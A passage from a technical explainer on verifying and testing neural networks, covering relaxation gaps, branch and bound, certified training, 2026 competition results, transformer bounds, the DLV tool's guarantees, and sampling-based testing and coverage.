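This "barrier" applies to methods that relax each nonlinear unit by itself, not to those that constrain several units jointly or split the problem into cases. The size of the gap was measured in experiments on particular networks, and a network trained for verification can have a much smaller gap.

Interval analysis has a stricter limit. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. They also proved that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, separated by a distance of 2, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with robustness that intervals can prove at that radius.

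The impossibility theorem is compatible with an earlier theorem by the same three researchers that seems to contradict it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function and any allowed error, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function to within that error. On any box of inputs, the interval computed for this network is also within that error of the function's true range. The network is chosen to suit a given error, whereas in the impossibility theorem the specification is chosen after the network and may be too fine for that network's error.

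*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a small example network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The true output range is [0, 1]. Interval bounds give [0, 2] because they allow both terms to be 1 at once, and linear bounds give [0, 1.5].

A bigger network can compute almost the same function without this problem. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N equal cells, and let sₖ(x) be the fraction of cell k that lies below x. Then

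(1/N) · Σₖ min(1, sₖ(x) + sₖ(y))

equals max(x, y) unless x and y fall in the same cell, where it is off by at most 1/(2N). The network can be built so that each unit's value only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow. Every unit then reaches its extremes at the same two corners of a box, and interval analysis is exact. The price is five ReLUs per cell, or 500 of them for an error of 0.005, against two in the original network.

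Albarghouthi points out that the general construction probably needs a network exponentially large in the size of the domain. The theorem therefore shows that no function is entirely beyond interval analysis, but it gives no practical way to find a network that is both accurate and easy to analyse.

Changing a network's representation can also make a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. Relusplitter, a tool whose output served as a benchmark in the 2026 competition, does this by converting a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units. How much over-approximation adds therefore depends on the network's weights and layers as well as the function they compute.

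### Buying precision back

One remedy is to add constraints that involve several units. On the toy network's square, every input satisfies

2h₁ − h₂ ≤ 11

If h₂ is off, then 4x₂ ≤ 3x₁ ≤ 6, so x₂ is at most 1.5 and h₁ is at most 5.5. If both units are on, the left-hand side is 7x₁ − 2x₂. Since 4x₂ is then at least 3x₁, this is at most 5.5x₁, which is at most 11. If only h₂ is on, the left-hand side is negative.

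The triangles don't imply this inequality, because each describes only one unit. Adding it lowers the upper bound on v₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ to 22, which lowers the upper line for g₁. Using the inequality again in the final calculation gives f ≥ −33 + 2h₂. Since h₂ is never negative, the lower bound is −33, which is exact.

Finding such inequalities takes the most computation. A group of k unstable units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and the tightest joint constraints must allow for all of them. Practical methods therefore use small groups, or search for useful inequalities during verification, as α,β-CROWN does with its cutting planes.

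Semidefinite relaxations relate all the units at once. Three conditions exactly define a ReLU output h with input z: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last one contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these new variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means roughly that no weighted sum of the original variables can have a negative square. This keeps some of the dependence between units that is lost when each unit is relaxed to its own triangle. But the matrix has a row and a column for every original variable, so it has about 47,000 distinct entries for a network with 300 units and five inputs, and would have over a billion for one with 50,000 units.

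Branch and bound, introduced in the previous section, can remove the excess entirely on ReLU networks, but how much work this takes depends heavily on where the verifier splits the range of x. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output of Hjort and Rezine's network never exceeds 1, and it repeatedly halves the range of x, keeping the half nearest to 1. After n halvings, the linear upper bound on the remaining strip is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is always above 1, so the search never ends. Even proving the weaker property that the output stays below 1.01 would require strips as narrow as 1/128 near x = 1.

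A single cut along the line y = x solves the problem, because the second ReLU is always on above that line and always off below it. Hjort and Rezine built a verifier that makes slanted cuts of this kind. On the ACAS Xu networks it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than an established tool that halves one input at a time. Each cut takes extra computation, because the verifier has to solve small linear programs to find the new bounds on the inputs.

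The order in which a verifier examines the parts also matters, mostly when the property is false. One counterexample ends the search, so the verifier can finish sooner by starting where a counterexample seems likely. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and up to 80 times on CIFAR-10 with such an ordering, and the method was particularly efficient on problems that turned out to have counterexamples. When the property is true, the verifier can't stop early because it has to close every branch.

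### Training networks to be easy to verify

Developers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. In ordinary training, the loss measures how wrong the network is on each training input. Interval-based training computes output intervals for a region around each input and applies the loss to the worst combination they allow, in which the correct class has its lowest score and the other classes have their highest. Reducing this loss narrows the intervals and makes the answers more accurate.

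The intervals overestimate what can go wrong, so training on them alone can sacrifice accuracy to prevent outputs that the network would never produce. Newer methods mix the interval loss with the loss on inputs found by an attack, which underestimates the worst case. Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks trained with one such method, MTL-IBP. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

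| Images and change allowed per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

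Good classifiers trained without such a constraint exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks trained for a change of 2/255 score more than ten points lower, and those trained for 8/255 score nearly forty points lower. A developer who wants a proof has to accept the whole loss, though not all of it is due to loose bounds, since being robust over a larger region is a harder task.

The first two rows also show how looseness can obscure a comparison. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but over twice as many of its problems timed out. Counting every timeout as robust would give the standard network 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. Each network's true figure lies between its certified accuracy and this upper figure, so the results don't establish which network is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about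 35 days of computation without an answer.

### What the tools could settle in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues recorded eight teams in the 2025 competition, and eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won again, running on a machine with a single 24 GB graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties (59%), found counterexamples to 1,182 (35%) and failed to settle 209 correctly (6%). Vibecheck came second with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples. It combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes, and branch and bound, and its developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding tool.

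The overall share is flattering. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and the winner settled all of those. Without them, the unsettled share rises to 9%. The winner's results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
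| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow changes to as many as all 150,528 input values. When the inputs in a region vary very little, most of the ReLUs may remain stable even in a huge network. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they account for more than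 a third of the properties the winner left unresolved.

The shares also aren't success rates for typical inputs. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove, to make the test harder. For another benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report that the 60 instances came from the six specially trained networks above, with harder problems deliberately overrepresented. The winner settled 38 of these, with a time limit averaging six minutes each. The results also depend on the time limits. A total of six hours per benchmark is practical for a competition, but a manufacturer certifying one aircraft component could wait much longer.

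### Transformers

The two transformers in the competition are small even by the standards of verification research. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each (a head is one copy of the attention operation), and they classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, the usual way transformers rescale values, with batch normalisation, which is affine after training. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255. The benchmark excludes properties for which an attack found a counterexample or that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples to check this claim against.

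Much of the difficulty comes from attention multiplying two quantities that both vary. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage" and trace many false alarms to the way existing methods bound these products. For example, if a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the standard lower bound on ab is −a − b − 1. The product is 1 both at a = b = −1 and at a = b = 1, but the bound gives 1 at the first point and −3 at the second. The bound a + b − 1 is also sound, and it gives −3 at the first point and 1 at the second.

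Taking the larger of the two bounds at each point would give a tighter bound, but not a linear one. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with a ReLU, using the identity max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p), and then relax that ReLU in the usual way. Choosing the slope of its lower line amounts to choosing a weighted average of the two bounds, so the techniques for tuning slopes still apply. They tested the method on 140 problems for each of ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The region consisted of small changes to the vectors that represent selected words. The method was more precise than the previous one on most problems, but it took longer.

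Ataei analyses a single attention head, which compares a "query" vector from one token (a word or part of a word) with "key" vectors from the others to determine how much to read from each. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. This hardness does not come from the softmax, which is often blamed for it.

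For the hard case, Ataei combines a semidefinite relaxation with an exact lower bound on the exponential. The resulting bound's error shrinks with the square of the region's radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the head's true range of movement. The error of interval bounds shrinks no faster than that range, so they stay loose by a fixed proportion however small the region gets. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the new bound was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

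Each of these bounds covers a single head, small changes to its input vectors, and one linear measure of its output. Together they don't prove a property of GPT-2 small as a whole, which has 12 blocks, each feeding its output to the next. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and current language models commonly have hundreds of billions. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, so a property of a whole reply involves hundreds of runs of the network, each depending on the tokens chosen before it.

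The safeNLP benchmark is an example of how researchers currently work around this. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each question and several rewordings of it into vectors. The region is the smallest box around those vectors, and the network to be verified is the small classifier that receives them. A proof covers the classifier on that box, but it doesn't guarantee that Sentence-BERT will map a new rewording into the box. Many points in the box also correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

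## How are sampled points chosen to represent a region?

Running a network on one input takes little compute at almost any network size, but enclosing all its possible outputs over a region gets harder as the network grows. Some methods therefore use a finite set of inputs chosen to represent the whole region. These inputs may be picked at random, spaced evenly, concentrated around the parts of an image that look important, or found by following the network's gradient towards likely failures. Most of this work is described as testing, but the tool DLV's search over finitely many points is described as verification.

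### DLV's manipulations and ladders

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built DLV (Deep Learning Verification) to search the region around an image for a change of class. An input in the region that changes the class is an adversarial example, a counterexample to local robustness. They claim that DLV "can guarantee that adversarial examples, if they exist, are found" for a given region "and family of manipulations". The strength of this guarantee depends almost entirely on which family is chosen.

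In DLV, a manipulation is a step that raises or lowers some of a point's coordinates by a fixed amount. The start and end of the step are opposite corners of a box. DLV runs the network on those two corners and uses them to represent every other point in the box.

There are eight possible steps from a point with two coordinates, since each coordinate can decrease, stay the same or increase, and at least one must change. The four diagonal steps span rectangles that together surround the point. Huang and colleagues call a set of steps valid if the starting point lies strictly inside the union of the rectangles they span, so that the steps cover every direction.

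A ladder is a chain of valid steps that starts at the original input and stops when the next step would leave the region. The ladders together form a tree, which has to meet two conditions. It must be complete, which means that it branches at every point into all the valid steps available there. It must also be covering, which means that the rectangles spanned along the ladders leave no part of the region out. If the class never changes along any ladder of such a tree, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations". The region itself is safe if the network is locally robust on it. Two theorems connect these notions:

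- Theorem 1: if the region is safe, it is safe with respect to any set of manipulations.
- Theorem 2: if the region is safe with respect to a set of manipulations, and those manipulations are minimal, the region is safe.

Theorem 1 follows almost immediately because every point on a ladder belongs to the region. Verifying the whole region relies on Theorem 2, which assumes that the steps are minimal. A step is minimal if every intermediate point in its rectangle has the same class as at least one of the step's ends. So if both ends of a minimal step have the same class, every point between them has that class too.

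Covering the region with rectangles is not enough by itself, as the toy network shows. Steps of size 2 from the square's centre, (0, 1), lead to the four corners and the four midpoints of the edges, and their rectangles cover the whole square. The lowest of the nine outputs is −30, at (2, 1), so all nine points satisfy f > −31. But the property is false on the square, because f is −33 at (2, 1.5). This point lies in the rectangle between (0, 1) and (2, 3), whose ends have outputs 6 and −12. The step between those ends is not minimal, but this cannot be detected from the nine outputs.

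Steps can be minimal if the space is discrete. Digital images store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no image lies between two that differ by one grey level in one pixel. Huang and colleagues justify their use of finitely many points this way. But a search in unit steps visits every image in the region, which is more than 10^1100 images for the box of handwritten digits in the first section. The DLV paper calls such a search "impractical" and states that "computing minimal manipulations is not practical". For a large network, even checking whether a given set of manipulations is minimal is generally intractable.

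### Refinement through the layers

DLV addresses this by starting with coarse steps and refining them in deeper layers. The activations of a hidden layer (the values of its units) can serve as coordinates just as pixels do, so DLV can take steps in hidden layers too. For each new layer, it picks a region large enough to cover the region from the previous layer, and steps fine enough that each earlier step corresponds to a chain of new ones. Points partway along a chain may correspond to inputs that the coarser steps skipped.

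By Theorem 3, if the steps in layer k refine those in layer k − 1, safety with respect to the steps in layer k implies safety with respect to the steps in layer k − 1. This relates two finite sets of steps and does not establish that the region is safe. Proving the region safe still requires the steps in some layer to be minimal, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot confirm in theory.

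A class change at a point in a hidden layer needs a further check, because no input in the region may produce those activations. DLV uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas about numbers, to look for such an input, and discards the point if there is none.

Points sampled in the input layer can miss a change of class that points sampled in a hidden layer reveal. In their smallest experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. They took the input (3.59, 1.11) and the square within 1 of it in each coordinate. The curve runs through that square, so the class changes within it, but all nine of DLV's points in the input layer have the same class. The network therefore counts as "safe with respect to the manipulations" in that layer, even though the region isn't safe. DLV then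 took steps along two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, and one of the new points had the other class.

The curve was visible in that case, but nobody can see one for an image with thousands of coordinates. We can't tell from DLV's points alone whether another round of refinement would have found a misclassification.

### What the implementation leaves out

To run on real image classifiers, DLV departs from its own theory in several ways.

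In each layer, the method searches only the activations furthest from the layer's average, which are assumed to carry the most explicit information, and holds the others fixed. For the MNIST network, it selected at most 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first layer. For VGG-16, it selected 20,000 of the 3,211,264 in the second layer, or about 0.6%.

DLV also assumes that features are independent. Each feature is a small group of dimensions, five in the image experiments, and DLV manipulates one group at a time. By the DLV paper's rough count, a joint search over 150 dimensions has on the order of 2^150 cases, while 30 separate groups of five have 30 × 2^5 = 960. Searching the groups separately can miss a class change that requires particular values in several groups at once.

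DLV's refinement between layers is approximate. Exact refinement tended to produce steps so small that the search took too long, so DLV accepts a chain of steps that passes within a set precision of its target. In the image experiments, the precision was 1.0, equal to the step size. Each selected activation could vary by up to 1 in either direction, so DLV tried it at one lower, unchanged and one higher. The argument from whole-number pixels does not apply to hidden activations, which are not restricted to whole numbers.

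| Network | Layer where the search starts | Dimensions selected | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | input | 2 | class change found in the first hidden layer |
| MNIST digits | first hidden | 150 | class change for most images within 100 changed dimensions |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | first hidden | 500 | class changes found in seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | first hidden | 1,000 | stop sign becomes a speed limit of 30 |
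| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | second hidden | 20,000 | one street sign unsafe, another "safe" |

DLV was effective at finding counterexamples. Within seconds, it altered an image of an 80 speed limit sign so that the network misclassified it as a 30 limit with 99% confidence. It changed the class of a street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 activations of VGG-16. It found no counterexample for the other street sign within its 20,000 dimensions and reported the image as safe. "Safe" means that no tested combination of steps changed the class, on one path through about 0.6% of one layer's activations. Theorem 2 does not extend this result to the images near the sign.

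Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks on 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to choose a few pixels to change. DLV found a counterexample for 79% of the images when it could change 150 dimensions and for 98% with 450. FGSM reached 97% and JSMA 99% at their most permissive settings. At those settings, JSMA's counterexamples were the closest to the originals, at an average distance of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for DLV and 0.32 for FGSM. The three methods searched different sets of images, so the comparison doesn't test DLV's guarantee, but it does show that a search designed for coverage had no clear advantage over attacks designed only to find counterexamples.

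### How surveys classify the guarantee

Later surveys differ on what DLV guarantees, partly because they use the same terms differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the original as always complete, and as sound when the search tree is minimal. That matches the two theorems if "sound" means that every "verified" answer is true. Huang and colleagues use the terms the other way round, calling the method sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. They seem to judge it as a search for counterexamples, where soundness means that the counterexamples it reports are real and completeness means that it misses none.

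The 2019 survey also includes a new implementation of DLV that avoids this problem. It first computes an over-approximation of the outputs with interval arithmetic, and it answers "holds" only if that set satisfies the property. It uses the sampled points only to look for counterexamples, and does not treat finding none as proof. The over-approximation makes this version sound, but it is incomplete, like any interval method.

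The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on DLV, describes DLV more favorably. It groups DLV with methods that compute converging upper and lower bounds, although DLV returns a verdict rather than bounds, and it repeats the claim that the framework finds any misclassification that exists. It adds that later work can guarantee minimality if a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change) is known. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, lists DLV among tools that rely on a constraint solver. It notes that verification is sound and complete only if the model of the network and the reasoning about it are both sound and complete. By that standard, using a solver does not by itself make DLV's answers exact.

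The 2019 reading is the most accurate. DLV's theory is correct, but its condition could not be checked on any of the image classifiers in the DLV paper.

### Random and evenly spaced points

If sampling is not claimed to verify the network, the points can be chosen for efficiency, favoring those most likely to reveal a failure or to represent the region fairly.

The simplest method draws points uniformly at random from the region. It requires no knowledge of the network, and independent draws allow statistical estimates of how much of the region violates the property. But random points cluster and leave gaps. In the toy network, the inputs that violate f > −30 fill about 0.4% of the square, so random sampling needs about 246 points on average to hit one.

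The points in a grid don't cluster, but their number multiplies with every added coordinate. Ten values for each of three coordinates make 1,000 points, and a fourth coordinate makes 10,000. A grid also has to be finished, because halfway through it has covered only one side of the region.

Low-discrepancy sequences keep the even spacing without either drawback. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the region, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps this number small however many points it has produced. Each coordinate of the Halton sequence comes from writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in some base and placing the reversed digits after the point. In base 2 this gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and each new value falls in one of the larger remaining gaps. For two coordinates, bases 2 and 3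 together give (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9) and so on.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) gives a practical reason to prefer such sequences: a tester can stop whenever the results have settled, whereas uniform random sampling needs many more runs between sensible stopping points. There is some evidence that they also find more failures. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing self-driving systems in simulation, compared Halton points with random ones in a scene where a pedestrian crosses the road. The Halton points were better spread out and revealed more failures, especially when there were few test runs.

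Evenly spaced points help less when the failures occupy a small, awkwardly shaped part of the region. On the toy network's square, the first Halton point that violates f > −30 is the 223rd, hardly better than the average for random sampling.

### Sampling scenes instead of pixels

Evenly spaced points are practical only when there are few coordinates, and an image has far too many. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, avoided this problem by sampling descriptions of scenes. Their image generator places a picture of a car on a picture of a road and adjusts the result. In their main illustration, three numbers between 0 and 1 set how far to the right the car is, how far away it is, and the contrast. The image has 1242 × 375 pixels with three colour values each, or about 1.4 million numbers, but the region to cover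 is only a three-dimensional cube.

The generator shrinks the car towards the road's vanishing point as the car moves away, so every sampled point is a plausible view of a car on a road. By contrast, most of the images in a pixel-space box are one photograph with noise added, and moving the car a metre to the left produces an image outside the box.

Dreossi and colleagues tested two object detectors on 1,000 rendered images of the same Honda Civic on the same country road, using a Halton sequence to spread the car's positions evenly. For each image they recorded the detector's confidence and how well its predicted outline overlapped the car's true one. SqueezeDet, a detector made for driving, did well in general but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO, a general-purpose detector, got worse with distance and had a blind area on the far left. Evenly spread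 points make both patterns easy to see, whereas accuracy averaged over a test set would hide them.

Rendering takes time, so they also suggest choosing each scene in the light of the previous ones. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, predicts the detector's score at every point u of the cube as a mean μ(u) with an uncertainty σ(u). The next scene to render is the one that minimises

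μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

for some constant β. A low value means either that the detector probably does badly there or that nobody has looked nearby. Raising β shifts the effort towards unexplored parts.

*DeepTest* (2017) instead selects test inputs by the neurons they activate. It applies changes such as fog, rotation, and different contrast or brightness to driving images, and selects combinations that activate neurons the earlier tests left inactive. Compared with the manual test inputs, the combined changes raised the share of neurons activated by 100% on average. The tests revealed thousands of erroneous behaviours in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition. This is strong evidence that the method finds faults, but it is much less clear that activating more neurons means covering more of a region, since two inputs can activate the same neurons and still get different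 answers.

### Search guided by image features

If no renderer is available and the region is a set of changes to one photograph, a tester can concentrate on the parts of the picture that matter most. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) find those parts with SIFT, a standard algorithm that detects distinctive spots in an image and gives each one a position, size and strength. They turn the spots into a probability distribution over pixels, so that the search tries pixels near strong spots more often. They compute this distribution from the image alone, without the network's weights or gradients.

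One method sets up the search as a two-player game. One player picks a feature, and the other picks pixels within it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. The game continues until the image changes class or leaves the region. An image that changes class earns a larger reward the closer it is to the original. Even small images have roughly 1000^20 possible positions, so the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games and spends more time on the opening moves that have led to higher rewards so far.

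If the search explored the whole game, it would find the closest counterexample among the images on a grid, where each coordinate differs from the original by a whole multiple of the step size τ. To cover images between the grid points, Wicker and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant and a sufficiently small τ. Their experiments don't meet that condition because, for simplicity, each manipulation sets a pixel value to its upper or lower limit. The search also stops after a time limit or when it no longer improves.

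The network that won a public traffic-light competition had an accuracy above 90%, but small changes to an image could change its answer. On 1,000 dashboard images of 37,632 numbers each, changing 4.85 numbers on average was enough, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. When Wicker and colleagues tried to make the network answer "green", they succeeded on all of the roughly 500 images that it had not already classified that way.

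Given one minute per image, the black-box feature-guided search changed an average of 14.1 input values to fool an MNIST classifier. Among attacks that use the network's internals, Carlini–Wagner, which uses gradients, changed 8.5 and JSMA changed 17 to 20. On CIFAR-10, the feature-guided search changed 9 values and Carlini–Wagner changed 5.8 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so Carlini–Wagner could have changed anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values, and the feature-guided search may well have done better on that dataset.

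### Gradient attacks as a choice of points

A gradient attack also selects points from the region, though it makes no attempt to represent the rest. It looks for the worst point it can find. An FGSM step moves every coordinate by the same amount ε:

x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

where J is a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. If ε is the full radius of the region, the step lands on a corner of the box. Projected gradient descent, which the previous section introduced, takes many smaller steps and can end up anywhere in the box.

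On the toy network, where the aim is to minimise f, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. At the centre, f equals x₁ + 6x₂, so both coordinates should decrease. One full FGSM step leads to the corner (−2, −1), where the output is 2. Steps of 0.5 lead from the centre to (−0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0), where both first-layer units are off and the computed gradient is zero, so the attack stops there with an output of 0. From the corner (2, −1), the same attack moves up the right-hand edge and reaches the true minimum of −33 at (2, 1.5) in five steps. Random sampling would need hundreds of points to get below −30.

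This is why attacks usually start from several points, and why they are the standard tool for refuting a property. The points they visit are very poor evidence for any other purpose. In Huang and colleagues' terms, an attack follows a ladder without branches, whose rectangles don't cover the region. Attacks also choose unusual points by design, so the share of those points that fail can't be used to estimate how often the network fails across the region.

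### The set of outputs, estimated from samples

The methods so far search for inputs that fail. Engineers sometimes want to estimate the whole set of outputs instead, for example to plan a path that keeps every position a robot might reach clear of obstacles. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, propose a simple method that samples inputs, runs the system on each, and takes the convex hull of the outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

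With a single output, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest result. The nine points used above for the toy network give [−30, 18], inside the true range of about [−33, 18.86]. With several outputs, the hull lies inside the true set if that set is convex. If the true set is curved like a banana, the hull fills part of the hollow with outputs that the network can't produce. If it also misses the tips, it is neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation.

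Lew and Pavone prove that as the number of samples goes to infinity, the hull of the sampled outputs converges with probability 1 to the convex hull of the true output set. The sampling distribution only has to give every part of the output set a nonzero chance of being reached. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the hull's error after a given number of samples. With a bound on how fast the system's output can change, they could enlarge the hull enough to guarantee that it contains the whole true set, but they developed the method for cases where good bounds are hard to get.

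The sampling distribution matters in practice because uniformly drawn inputs do not give uniformly spread outputs, and a new output that falls inside the existing hull does not enlarge it. Lew and Pavone therefore use a method based on gradient attacks. After a first round of random samples, they move each input in the direction that pushes its output away from the centre of the hull, and move it back if it leaves the region. On a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which predicts the motion of a simple vehicle over ten time steps, the resulting hulls consistently covered more of the true set than hulls from random sampling alone. Coverage still decreased with each time step. A method that computes guaranteed enclosures was too conservative over the longer horizons, even when Lew and Pavone gave it the exact Lipschitz constant.

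They also used the hulls to plan a path for a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, taking 100 samples and one adversarial step. Computing the whole plan took 875 milliseconds on a laptop. They note that the estimate can quickly rule out a hopeless route but cannot guarantee that the chosen route is safe.

### The case for sampling

Sampling has real advantages over enclosing the outputs, and they are largest where over-approximation is weakest.

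Sampling requires only the ability to run the network. Someone who tests a product through its maker's interface may have no access to the weights, which a verifier needs to compute bounds. Wicker and colleagues needed only the network's outputs. Lew and Pavone's basic method requires only that the system be continuous and its inputs bounded.

Testing a sampled point takes one run of the network, whatever its architecture. Because the inputs are specific numbers, attention needs no relaxation and no over-approximation error builds up from layer to layer. A larger network makes each run slower but no less exact. The runs are independent, so the tester can do them in parallel and choose how many to do based on the time available.

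A failure found by sampling is a real error by the network, not a false alarm, unless the test's expected answer is wrong. Developers can examine the failing input and add it to the training data. Wicker and colleagues printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances, and the detector still misread it.

But the strongest argument for sampling is that it can be used on the regions that matter. The properties people care about in a self-driving car involve pedestrians, fog and the positions of other vehicles. No simple formula in pixel values describes "all views of a car on this road", but a renderer can produce any one of those views on request. To enclose the same region soundly, a verifier would have to treat the renderer as additional layers of the network and bound everything it does, or replace the region with a box of pixel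 values that contains very few actual scenes. In one of the *Paracosm* tests, a driving network that had learned to follow a red car in front of it also slowed down when a red car came the other way. Checking a box of small pixel changes around any one photograph would probably not have revealed this fault.

The renderer limits this argument, because the samples can show only the effects of scene parameters that it allows to vary. Dreossi and colleagues found their two blind spots with one car on one background, and they note that a full comparison of the detectors would need combinations of different cars and backgrounds. The choice of car and the choice of background would each add a coordinate for the samples to cover.

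## How much of a region does a finite sample cover?

Whether a finite sample covers a region depends on the standard, and a sample can do very well by one standard and very badly by another. A sample covers the region by distance if every input in the region lies close to some sampled point. It covers the region by volume if its results hold for most of the inputs there. It covers the region by behaviour if the sampled inputs put the network through most of the internal states it can reach.

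### Distance to the nearest sampled point

The covering radius of a sample is the largest distance from any input in the region to its nearest sampled point. As before, distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm).

Suppose the region is the unit cube, where each of d coordinates runs from 0 to 1. The inputs within r of a sampled point form a box of width 2r and volume (2r)^d. N such boxes have a total volume of N(2r)^d, so they can cover the cube, whose volume is 1, only if

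N ≥ (1/(2r))^d

For r = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5^d, which is 25 points in two dimensions, 3,125 in five, and about 10^548 in 784, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. A grid with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in every coordinate covers the region with exactly this many points, so the bound can't be improved for this r.

The count depends on the size of r relative to the region. The box with ε = 0.1 around a digit is 0.2 wide in each coordinate, so the original image is within 0.1 of every point in it. A covering radius below 0.1 needs a separate point for each of the box's 2^784 corners, or about 10^236 points, because any two corners differ by 0.2 in at least one coordinate and no point can be closer than 0.1 to both. With a billion samples, the covering radius is therefore no smaller than with the original image alone.

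Sampling scenes instead of pixels helps only when the scenes have few coordinates. In a cube with three coordinates, a thousand points can have a covering radius of 0.05. With ten coordinates, the cube has 1,024 corners, and a thousand points cannot reduce the radius below 0.5, which a single point at the center already achieves.

A sample with covering radius r has a point in every box of width 2r inside the region, so it can't miss a set of counterexamples that contains such a box. In the toy network, the triangle of inputs that violate f > −30 contains a square about 0.145 wide, so a 28 × 28 grid is certain to hit it. The grid has 784 points (the match with the number of pixels is a coincidence), about three times as many as uniform random sampling needs on average to find a counterexample, but 784 random points would still miss the triangle about 4% of the time. The tester doesn't normally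 know how large the set of counterexamples is, though, so turning a covering radius into a proof requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which a later section discusses.

### What low-discrepancy sequences improve

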